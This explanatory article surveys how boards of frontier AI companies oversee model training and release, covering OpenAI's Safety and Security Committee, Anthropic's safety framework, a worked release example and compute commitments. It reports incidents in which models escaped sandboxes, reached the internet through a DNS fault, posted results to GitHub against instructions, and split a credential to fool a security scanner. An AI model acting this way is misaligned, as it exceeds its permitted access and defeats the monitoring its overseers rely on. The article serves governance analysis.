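# Board oversight of strategic risk and deployment decisions at frontier AI companies

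## How AI companies decide to release a model, and what a board of directors does

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. For each model, someone has to decide whether to train it, whether to let the company's own staff use it, whether to release it to the public, and under what safeguards. Executives make most of these decisions and answer to a board of directors. In the past few years, some companies have given the board a role in their rules for handling dangerous models. Lawyers, researchers and the companies disagree about how large that role should be and whether directors are well placed to perform it.

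### What a board is

A board of directors holds final legal authority over a company. Shareholders elect the directors of an ordinary corporation. A non-profit has no shareholders, so its sitting directors usually choose their own successors. The board leaves daily operations to management, meaning the chief executive and the other executives, and reserves a few large matters, such as a merger or a share issue, for its own vote. It also appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, and much of its influence comes from that power, even in years when it doesn't use it.

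The chief executive often has a seat on the board, and founders and large investors sometimes do too. An independent director is a board member who is not an executive and has no material tie to the company beyond the seat. American stock exchanges require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Because they are outsiders, though, these directors learn about the company mainly from the managers whose work they are supposed to judge.

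Full boards commonly meet four to ten times a year. They leave closer work to committees, small groups of directors who take on one subject, such as the accounts or executives' pay, and report back. A board safety committee covers the safety and security of a company's models. OpenAI has one, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The board of Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, oversees DeepMind alongside search, advertising and cloud computing.

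OpenAI's for-profit arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. These are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Directors must therefore consider more than profit when a release is lucrative and risky, but they can decide how much weight to give each interest.

### From training to release

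OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. Deployment means putting a model to use, and "release" is the everyday word for deployment to customers and the public. Astra, the model that OpenAI was preparing for release in the summer of 2026, is a useful example.

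During research, staff train and test a model in sandboxes, computing environments that restrict what it can reach. OpenAI says it does this because it cannot yet rely on alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without live internet access, monitors them, and has teams of its strongest models look for ways out of the sandbox. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news account of the document, adds that a central control can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

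Evaluations, the tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave, start at this stage. Their results feed into the company's safety framework, its published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for "High" and "Critical" capability. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, a High model needs security controls during development and safeguards against severe harm before deployment (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). A Critical model needs those safeguards during development too, even if the company doesn't plan to deploy it.

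Astra was the first OpenAI model to be designated Critical. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged that with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The designation affected how the company could safely use Astra internally as much as it affected the terms of sale.

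Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold requires judgment as well as test scores. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which documents the company's compliance with Californian and European law, treats a high enough score as a sign that a model may have reached a threshold. Staff then consider further evidence, such as experts' attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour and costly third-party evaluations, before making what the framework calls a holistic judgment. In some cases where staff could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, OpenAI has treated it as if it had. Directors therefore receive staff's interpretation of the test results and other evidence.

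OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews this material. It receives one report on the model's capabilities and another on the planned safeguards, then recommends a course of action to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that leadership may also decide without the group's participation. The SSC can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. The Straits Times described much the same arrangement in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse CEO decisions* in December 2023, soon after the board had briefly ousted Sam Altman as chief executive.

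So directors get involved after evaluators, advisers and executives, and they have a power to reverse decisions more than a duty to make them. In the November document, which is even looser, OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the SSC. This wording does not commit anyone to bringing a given decision to a director.

All of this matters more because a model can be dangerous before it is released. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got past the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of OpenAI's report, the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI had no plan to release. A board that voted only on releases would not have voted on this model.

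A smaller case followed on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a fault in the set-up of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to look at it three minutes later, and staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Boards don't meet that quickly, but directors can ask beforehand who has the authority to stop a run and what must be true before it restarts.

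In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It also reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and feedback, on the latest models the company meant to deploy. By 28 September, OpenAI had gone further, calling in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If companies adopt that practice, they will have a written argument for each decision to continue training, which a director could ask to read.

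Internal deployment takes the model out of the sandbox. Employees use it for practical work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk. Before deploying a model internally, it tests the model's alignment and its "monitorability", roughly how reliably a monitor can spot bad behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. It also installs the filters that the public version will later have, which are meant to block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

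A company's tests can miss risky behaviour in a new model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work unaided for long periods. Instructed to post the results of one task only to Slack, the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted them to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. On another occasion it split an access credential into two fragments so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and restored limited use under closer monitoring. This account comes from OpenAI itself, which chose which incidents to publish but has no obvious reason to invent them.

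External deployment quickly increases the number and variety of users, and some of them will try to use the model to cause harm. OpenAI runs further evaluations, publishes results in a document called a system card, and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. Someone must also judge the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. The *Frontier Governance Framework* bars deployment of a model whose residual risk is too high until further safeguards reduce it. If OpenAI accepts the risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate them. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

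### Setting, approving and testing strategy

The decisions described so far each concern a single model. A broader deployment strategy guides them, setting out how fast, to whom and under what safeguards the company deploys its models. Three verbs describe what a board might do with this strategy, and much of the disagreement over boards arises because people have different verbs in mind.

- Setting strategy is working out the course of action and choosing among alternatives.
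- Approving strategy is voting yes or no on a course that management has worked out.
- Testing strategy is probing the assumptions, evidence and alternatives behind a course, and fixing in advance what would count against it.

Strategic risk is the risk that the chosen course is wrong, whereas an operational failure is a fault in carrying it out. The DNS episode was an operational failure, because OpenAI meant to keep the model off the open internet and a flaw in the set-up let the model reach it. The company's commitment to "iterative deployment" is a strategy. OpenAI gives a model to a limited group, watches for failures, learns from them and then widens access. This approach assumes that early failures will be small, that monitors will notice them, and that the company will still be able to pull the model back. If one of those assumptions is false, the result could be disastrous even if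 staff carry out every step without a mistake. A director testing this strategy would want to know what sort of failure, at what stage, would persuade management that it had stopped working.

Operational and strategic risks overlap in practice. OpenAI drew a strategic lesson from the apparent sandbox fault in the Hugging Face break-in, which was that the company should not depend on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. Repeated operational failures may be the best evidence a board gets that the company's strategy is unsound.

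Ordinary legal advice to directors tends to focus on operations. *AI Safety*, a 2024 memo by Kumayama, Levi and colleagues from the law firm Skadden, suggests asking management whether it has tested an AI tool for safety, accuracy and fairness before deployment, and what part human oversight plays in its use. It also includes a strategic question for boards to ask where the risk is high, which is whether an AI system is the best approach at all. The memo is for companies in general, most of which could use other software instead. A frontier AI company has no such alternative, so the closest equivalent question for its directors is whether to build or release a particular model now.

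### What the companies have put in writing

Few companies' written policies give directors much of this work. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI published an evaluation that graded twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is oversight by a risk committee of the board. A score of 0% means that the framework does not mention the subject, 10% that it barely acknowledges it, 25% that it partly addresses it, and 90% that it covers it in comprehensive detail.

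OpenAI and Naver, the South Korean internet company, each scored 90% on it. Anthropic scored 25%. Its board approved changes to the company's policy and received reports on capabilities and safeguards, but had no designated risk committee. The other nine (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI) scored 10% or below. The evaluators found that in most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to proceed with a model.

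These marks are not a ranking of boards. OpenAI's 90% reflects powers that its directors may use at their discretion, and a board that never used them would earn the same mark. Naver's framework leaves final decisions to the board or its risk management committee, but Naver scored only 18% for risk governance as a whole, where Anthropic came first with 49%. Anthropic's low mark for board oversight reflects the missing committee. On a related criterion, oversight by a body outside the board, it scored 75%, the highest of the twelve companies, for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of financially disinterested trustees with power to elect directors. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has a "Frontier AI Governance Board", but it consists of the company's general counsel and other managers, and the evaluators count it as a management committee.

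More fundamentally, the evaluation grades written commitments, not conduct, so a company with careful habits and a thin document would score lower than one with a fine document and poor follow-through. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without the published evaluation results that its framework had promised. They also acknowledge that they check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good.

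The marks also predate changes the companies made in 2026. Anthropic's marks are for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026 with a version that no longer commits it to pause unilaterally. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November it signed agreements giving four outside evaluators access to its internal models, partly to meet its commitments under a White House accord, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

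## The view that boards should test deployment strategy and management should set it

Some people think executives should set a company's deployment strategy and directors should test it. A yes-or-no vote on the finished plan would not be the main part of the directors' job.

### Why leave the strategy to management

The most practical reason for management to set deployment strategy is that boards lack the time to do it. In September 2026 Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. On 9 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two variants of one underlying model. A board that meets four to ten times a year could not have designed all these releases. Its members would have joined each one part-way through and relied on board papers, while the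 staff who had trained and tested the model worked on it every day.

Designing a release also takes detailed knowledge of what the filters block, what customers are asking for and how much computing capacity is available. Outside directors get most of this second-hand. They may still be able to ask the right questions about a plan they could not have designed, as an examiner can about a thesis she could not have written.

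The better argument for leaving deployment strategy to management is probably that directors who write a release plan will find it harder to judge impartially. This would apply even if they had unlimited time and expertise. They will later have to decide whether the plan is failing, and by then their reputations depend on the answer. If they stay out of the drafting, at least one group with authority over the company can assess the plan without defending its own work. Staying out also keeps responsibility clear. If a chief executive carries out the board's plan and it goes wrong, he can fairly point out that the plan was the board's, which makes it hard for the board to hold him to account.

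The line between setting strategy and testing it is blurry. A director who repeatedly asks why nobody has considered a staged release is in effect proposing one. Defenders of this view can accept that, provided that management makes the decision and can reject the idea if it explains why.

### Why approval is weaker than testing

A vote on release lets directors refuse, but it gives them less control than it seems to because it comes late. By then, staff have trained the model, chosen and run the tests, and settled on a launch plan, and the sales team may have told customers what to expect. Staff either leave the options they rejected out of the board paper or include a paragraph explaining why those options were worse. Directors can then choose only between the plan and no plan. They will mostly vote yes, which may be the right decision on the evidence they have.

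It is also harder for a director to reject a proposal than to question it. Voting down a release means telling the chief executive, in front of colleagues, that months of work were mistaken, without having a worked-out alternative. Directors therefore tend to do it only in emergencies. Asking for another test is much less confrontational, so they can do it even when they expect to support the proposal.

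Testing management's strategy also lets directors examine how staff produced the evidence, which they would take as given in a vote. Staff who want to release a model can, without being dishonest, stop testing it once they get a number they find acceptable. They have less room to do this if directors have already asked what number would change management's mind.

Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that each company's safety framework should specify in advance a measurable sign of danger and how well safeguards must work once that sign appears. An explicit limit also lets outsiders see when a company relaxes it. All twelve companies they assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The companies' thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. A director using that wording cannot tell afterwards whether management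 stayed within its limit.

A board can fix too much in advance. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company decided in October 2024 that having its board pre-approve evaluations was impractical because its most accurate tests changed too often. This is a fair objection to fixing a particular test, but a weaker one to fixing the question and the limit, such as how often a determined attacker may get past the safeguards, and letting staff update the method.

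Board approval is still useful because it puts directors on record and makes management write down its reasons. A board can also test a plan and then vote on it. Proponents of this view claim only that the vote adds little if nobody has tested the plan.

### One release proposal, three boards

An invented example shows the difference. A company has a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. Staff tested its safeguards by trying 400 times to trick it into writing a working cyberattack. Six attempts (1.5%) succeeded, which is below the company's 2% limit for general release. Management expects the model to earn $60 million a week and recommends releasing it to all 40 million users.

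A board that sets strategy replaces this plan with its own, releasing the model first to 500,000 established business customers and then to everyone six weeks later. The new plan may well be better, but the directors picked those figures in an afternoon and no one on the staff has argued for them. If monitors report trouble in the third week, the directors will be judging their own work.

A board that approves strategy can read that 1.5% is below 2%, ask the chief executive whether he is comfortable, and vote yes without anyone breaking a rule.

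A board that tests strategy starts by asking what result would have changed the recommendation. Nine successful tricks in 400 attempts, three more than the evaluation found, would have stopped the release, since eight is exactly 2%. Chance strongly affects counts this small. If the 400 attempts were a fair sample, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the result) runs from about 0.6% to 3.2%, so the evaluation can't show whether the model is safely inside the limit or well outside it.

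So the directors order a second evaluation, by a different team, with 1,600 attempts. It takes two weeks and delays about $120 million of revenue. This time 48 attempts (3%) succeed, and the confidence interval, about 2.2% to 4.0%, is entirely above the limit. The first evaluation had used too few attempts, though nobody had cheated.

Under the company's rule, general release now has to wait for a better filter, which staff expect to finish in six weeks. The board asks management to compare waiting with staged access. Suppose one user in 100,000 makes a serious attempt at misuse each week. Releasing to all 40 million users would mean 400 attempts a week, 12 of them successful, for a total of 72 successes over the six weeks. Releasing to only the 500,000 business customers would mean five attempts a week and about 0.9 successes over the same period. The number would probably be lower still,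 because the company knows who these customers are.

| | Original plan | Staged access | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users during the six weeks | 40 million | 500,000 | 0 |
| Expected successful misuses | 72 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Revenue during the six weeks | $360 million | $30 million | $0 |

Management picks staged access, partly for the revenue and partly to see how the model behaves in real use. This is much the same plan that the strategy-setting board came up with, except that management can explain each figure.

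The directors still want a withdrawal condition, a number of confirmed misuses at which the company pulls the model back. If the estimate of 0.9 misuses is right and misuses happen independently, there is a 23% chance of seeing two or more, but only a 6% chance of seeing three or more. If misuse is really four times as common as management thinks, the chance of three or more rises to about 70%. Three is therefore a reasonable trigger, although it would miss the worse case about three times in ten. Management adopts it and names an executive who will cut off access within a day, without waiting for a meeting. A careful director would also ask what share of misuse the monitors catch. If they catch half, three confirmed cases probably mean about six in total.

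The board's testing cost this company about $450 million compared with the original plan: $120 million for the second evaluation and $330 million for the slower start. In this example, the money appears well spent. If the second evaluation had come back at 1.4%, the board would have paid $120 million to confirm what management had already told it. If directors order a second evaluation every time, staff will begin to plan around it as a formality, so directors have to reserve it for cases where a result is close to the limit or rests on little evidence.

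### Testing pace, access and spending

The same questions apply to the strategy behind all the releases, and breadth of access is the part closest to the example. Anthropic makes Mythos 5.2 available to vetted organisations through verification programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research. A director could ask how often the wrong customer passes the vetting, and what evidence would persuade management to move a capability from the vetted version to the public one, or back.

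Spending is easier to overlook, because a contract for computing capacity doesn't look like a decision about safety. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Observer reports that the version of its prospectus filed on 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest stretches to 2045. Anthropic had blacked out the total in its first public filing in October. An outside estimate of about $800 billion circulated then, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warned that it mixed firm commitments with spending that might never happen.

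Many of the contracts are hard to get out of. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters story carried by CNA about an earlier and smaller confidential draft, reported that Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of the commitments, or would have to pay for them regardless of use. If the company uses less of Google's capacity than it promised to buy, it pays Google the difference. Agreements with xAI, then worth up to $84.5 billion, were a large exception because Anthropic could cancel most of that amount with 90 days' notice.

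Anthropic has to keep growing to pay for its compute deals. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated that the five largest would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered the capacity. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $46 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026. It rose to around $17 billion in the third quarter, which is still only $68 billion a year. Most of the revenue comes from customers who pay by usage and can cut back quickly if a rival offers a better model.

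A spending decision can limit later deployment decisions. In 2029, for example, directors might think a new model needs another six months of safety work, and management might truthfully reply that the delay could leave the company unable to make payments it has no right to cancel. Nobody would have overridden the safety framework, but the company would have narrowed its choices when it signed the contracts years earlier, and a board vote on the release would come too late to widen them.

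A board that wanted to test the strategy would therefore do so before the company signed the contracts. It could ask how much growth the contracts assume, which ones the company could leave and at what price, and what would happen to its finances if it held back its best model for six months. It could also get management to agree to a financial minimum, such as enough cash to cover a year of commitments without income from a new model.

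Anthropic would currently pass that test. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* put its cash and short-term investments at about $132 billion at the end of September, against roughly $70 billion of commitments due within twelve months. The company expected to raise about $85 billion more from the share sale and a private placement. The pressure is more likely to come later, as the capacity arrives.

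It may also apply less to training than to sales. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took up at most 27% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026, with most of the rest going to training, research and internal use. The company says that customers want more capacity than it has, and in the third quarter it bought $5 billion of extra short-term capacity at higher prices. If Anthropic paused a training run, it could presumably use some of the freed capacity to serve paying customers. That would offset some of the cost of the pause while customers still wanted the existing models, which might not be long if competitors kept releasing better ones.

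None of this means the contracts were a mistake. Anthropic argues that access to computing power is becoming the main constraint on AI development, and it usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Blocking the contracts would also have been a strategic bet. But directors ought to have known which later choices they were giving up, and management was in the best position to tell them.

The pace of AI development is the hardest part of Anthropic's strategy to determine. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called in September for the industry to improve its models more slowly. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that the company's mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. But the newsletter thezvi concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, and that its business plan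 depends on using AI to develop AI faster.

A director could reasonably ask what would make the company accept a delay that its rivals did not share. Anthropic has partly answered this in writing. If it has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so the firm promise to wait alone applies when waiting would do the least harm to its competitive position. A second commitment can apply in a close race, but only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make such an argument. Anthropic will then delay as needed until its own models reduce risk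 at least as much as those competitors' models do. Neither commitment covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, which is the case a board would most want to know about. For cases its commitments don't cover, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

### What Anthropic's board does under its safety framework

Anthropic's arrangements come fairly close to this view. Management makes the decisions, and the board receives a good deal of material to test. Under the current version of its framework, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the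 staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to train or deploy as a result.

They send the decision to the board only after that, along with the report and the internal criticism. The criticism is valuable because it lets directors see where Anthropic's own experts disagreed, which a polished board paper would normally hide. But directors see it only after the decision is made, and the reports come out more slowly than the models do.

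The board has to approve a Risk Report only when "marginal risk" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. Involving directors here is sensible, since a company in a race will be tempted by that argument. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that elects most of Anthropic's directors, must also approve the report. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and so judges whether marginal risk played a "major role". The officer is also one of the two people who would otherwise approve the report without the board.

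Directors also approve changes to the framework itself, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose. In doing so, they approve strategy in the full sense. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original framework committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Under the rules then in force, the board had to approve the February 2026 rewrite that replaced this commitment, a decision that few votes on a single model could match in importance.

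The trust has more power than the board to get an outside check on a Risk Report. It can require an external review and approves the choice of reviewers, while the board is only consulted about them. The board can require a review only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and directors judge that the public version leaves out too much for an outsider to assess the risk. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, so directors will often read it without the critique that would help them most. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the external review first.

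The board hears about possible breaches of the policy every quarter, and promptly if the company confirms one that involves a material safety risk. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director receives it directly. These channels suit a board that tests management's strategy, because some of the information reaches directors without passing through the executives who made the decision.

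Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had not seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board on release decisions. That fits the framework, under which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make those decisions.

### The White House accord

The other arrangement close to this view is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement that President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. Companies are to run internal controls on their models, have an internal team check that the controls work, have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check again, and have an independent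 board committee oversee the whole system. The committee receives reports from the internal teams and the outside evaluators and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

Neither Mascellino nor Business Standard describes any power for the committee to approve or block a release under the accord. On its face, the accord seems to follow the testing view, because the committee gets evidence from people outside management and stays involved until the fault is fixed.

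But the accord mostly covers whether controls work as intended, and a company can have excellent controls and a reckless strategy. Its monitoring might catch every sandbox escape while it trained models faster than anyone could understand them, or signed contracts that made a pause too expensive. A committee that kept strictly to the accord would find the operational failures but could miss the strategic risk. The accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. For now, each company can decide what counts as passing.

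Two of the signatories have since made parts of such a system public. OpenAI's November agreements with four outside evaluators belong to the third layer. For the fourth layer, The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's prospectus disclosed in October that its board has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic had lost marks in SaferAI's 2025 evaluation for lacking such a committee. It is unclear whether the accord had anything to do with the committee, which Anthropic may well have formed earlier. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee certainly predates the accord.

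### Whether testing has any force without a vote

Critics of this view object that a chief executive can listen to all of the directors' questions and still release the model as planned.

In an ordinary company, a chief executive who disregards the board takes a risk, because the board can dismiss him even if it never votes on releases. When directors order a second evaluation, they are giving an instruction, and ignoring it is more serious than disagreeing with their opinion. Conditions fixed in advance also constrain management, partly as a vote would. If management has said in writing that nine successes in an evaluation would stop a release, and the next evaluation finds twelve, it has to explain itself to directors who have that number on record. The record could also matter in court, where directors may have to show that they responded to warnings.

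However, a company can rewrite its own conditions. Anthropic made a commitment to pause in 2023 and rewrote it in early 2026. It gave a serious reason, that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on. The episode gives little support for relying on a board vote, because the directors already had a vote on changes to the framework and this did not preserve the commitment.

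The objection is strongest when time is short. Suppose management refuses to run the second evaluation, or runs it, gets 3%, and decides to release the next morning anyway. A board that can only ask questions cannot stop the release at that point, and dismissing the chief executive is a slow and blunt way to delay a product.

Defenders of testing should probably concede that boards need a limited power to delay a release. Directors could hold a release for a fixed period until management has answered a specific question. In the invented example, the delay would have lasted 14 days and cost $120 million, which management could budget for. Directors would only have to decide whether they had received the result they asked for, not whether the model was safe enough, and management would still write the plan. The committee in the White House accord seems to need at least this much power. It is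 supposed to ensure that companies fix the faults their auditors find, which will be hard if management can release a model before its faults are fixed.

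## The view that a board committee should have the final say on releases

Some people want a committee of independent directors to be able to block a release until the committee changes its mind. They want this because, if the committee could only delay a release until management answered a question, management would still have the final say. It could give a poor answer and go ahead.

### Why executives should not have the last word

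A chief executive has to decide on a release when it is hardest to refuse, and even an honest and careful one feels the pressure to approve it. Customers are waiting, a competitor may be about to launch something similar, and the company owes money for computing capacity whether or not it has a new model to sell.

Even an executive who resists temptation may approve a release that is good for the company but bad for everyone else. Suppose that delaying a release by a month would cost the company $300 million and reduce the chance of a major cyberattack by 0.2 percentage points. If the attack would do $500 billion of damage, the delay would prevent an expected $1 billion of harm. But if the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage, the delay would save it an expected $100 million, which is less than the delay costs. An executive looking after shareholders would therefore release the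 model, while a director who fully counted the harm to the public would wait. These numbers are invented, and nobody could estimate the real ones so precisely, but the two calculations differ whenever most of the damage would fall on outsiders.

Some of the harm is also irreversible. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it can't take back an attack method that a user has already extracted from it. It also can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company that delays unnecessarily loses some revenue but can still release the model later. So when the evidence is unclear, a mistaken delay is usually easier to correct than a mistaken release. This argument is weaker if a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model, or if the people who defend computer systems need the new model as badly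 as attackers want it.

Supporters also think that giving the committee the final say would improve the directors' scrutiny, because an executive trying to meet a launch date would have to give them good answers, not just quick ones, if they could stop the launch.

### A committee required by law

No law obliged OpenAI to create its Safety and Security Committee. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose that state corporate law should require every AI start-up to have a board committee on AI safety. The two law professors studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and concluded that the companies' unusual structures had not prevented the conflicts of interest and boardroom disputes found in ordinary companies. They emphasize the departures of safety researchers from OpenAI, including the two leaders of its "superalignment" team, who resigned in May 2024. The departures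 are good evidence of a serious disagreement inside the company, but weaker evidence that a board committee would have resolved it.

The committee would consist of three independent directors with expertise in AI safety. It would recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require periodic audits, and set up a way to hold management to the framework. Fan and Nguyen concede that the committee would burden start-ups that need their money to build models, but they think the danger justifies the cost. They model it on the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies. The federal regulation they cite as a precedent mainly requires companies to disclose whether they have such committees, while the duty to have them comes largely from stock-exchange rules.

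Fan and Nguyen do not give their committee explicit power over releases. Their committee would recommend a framework and order audits, which would suit people who want directors to test strategy at least as well as people who want directors to have the final say. The second group could borrow the legal requirement but would have to add the power to stop a release. They would also have to deal with differences in state corporate law, because a company that disliked the requirement could reincorporate in a state without it.

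### How OpenAI's committee got its powers

OpenAI's committee initially had no power over releases and could only make recommendations to the full board. The board created it on 28 May 2024, six months after Sam Altman's brief dismissal as chief executive. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it, including Altman. Five senior technical staff also belonged to it, including the heads of safety systems and security. Its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. Altman was therefore helping to review decisions for which he was responsible, alongside people who worked for him.

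OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (16 September 2024) describes the outcome of the review. The committee became independent and no longer included Altman. Its chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Executives would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and it would receive reports on how models behaved after release. It would also approve the company's framework for judging whether a model was fit to launch.

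The reform gave the committee a role in stopping releases, but left unclear whether it could act alone or needed the support of the full board, on which Altman still sat. The committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", and this oversight included authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. In a document for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the authority as the committee's own. The board resolution of 15 September 2024 that defines the committee's powers would presumably settle the question, but OpenAI has not published it.

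Two state attorneys general then secured commitments about the committee. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, and at first proposed that the non-profit stop overseeing the business. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, and Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of non-profits incorporated there, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. After negotiations, OpenAI kept the non-profit in control, and in October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring, subject to conditions.

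The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (27 October 2025) contains the most important condition for releases. It confirms that OpenAI's committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee can therefore do more than check whether management applied its rules correctly. It can also decide that a threshold is too lenient, or that the tests behind a passing result were too weak. Short of halting a release, it could require, for example, a smaller first group of users.

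Other terms of the memorandum are meant to separate the committee from the company's commercial interests. The committee stays with the OpenAI Foundation. Its chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the information that its directors regularly receive. On safety and security issues, the company's directors and the committee's members must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests. In the example of the $300 million delay, they would therefore count the full $1 billion of expected harm to the public, not just the company's $100 million share.

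The restructuring created a legal difficulty because the committee belongs to the Foundation, but a separate corporation builds and releases the models, and one corporation's directors can't ordinarily give orders to another corporation's staff. The memorandum therefore provides for a contract between the two, giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI had to send the contract to the attorney general. It had not made the terms public by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups critical of the restructuring.

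The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists very similar conditions, including the same power to halt releases, rule that only the mission counts on safety, and bar on the chair's joining the company's board. Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be people who did not serve on the company's board. Stokel-Walker reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment appears to meet this condition a few weeks before the deadline. Many of the other directors still sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it would be hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

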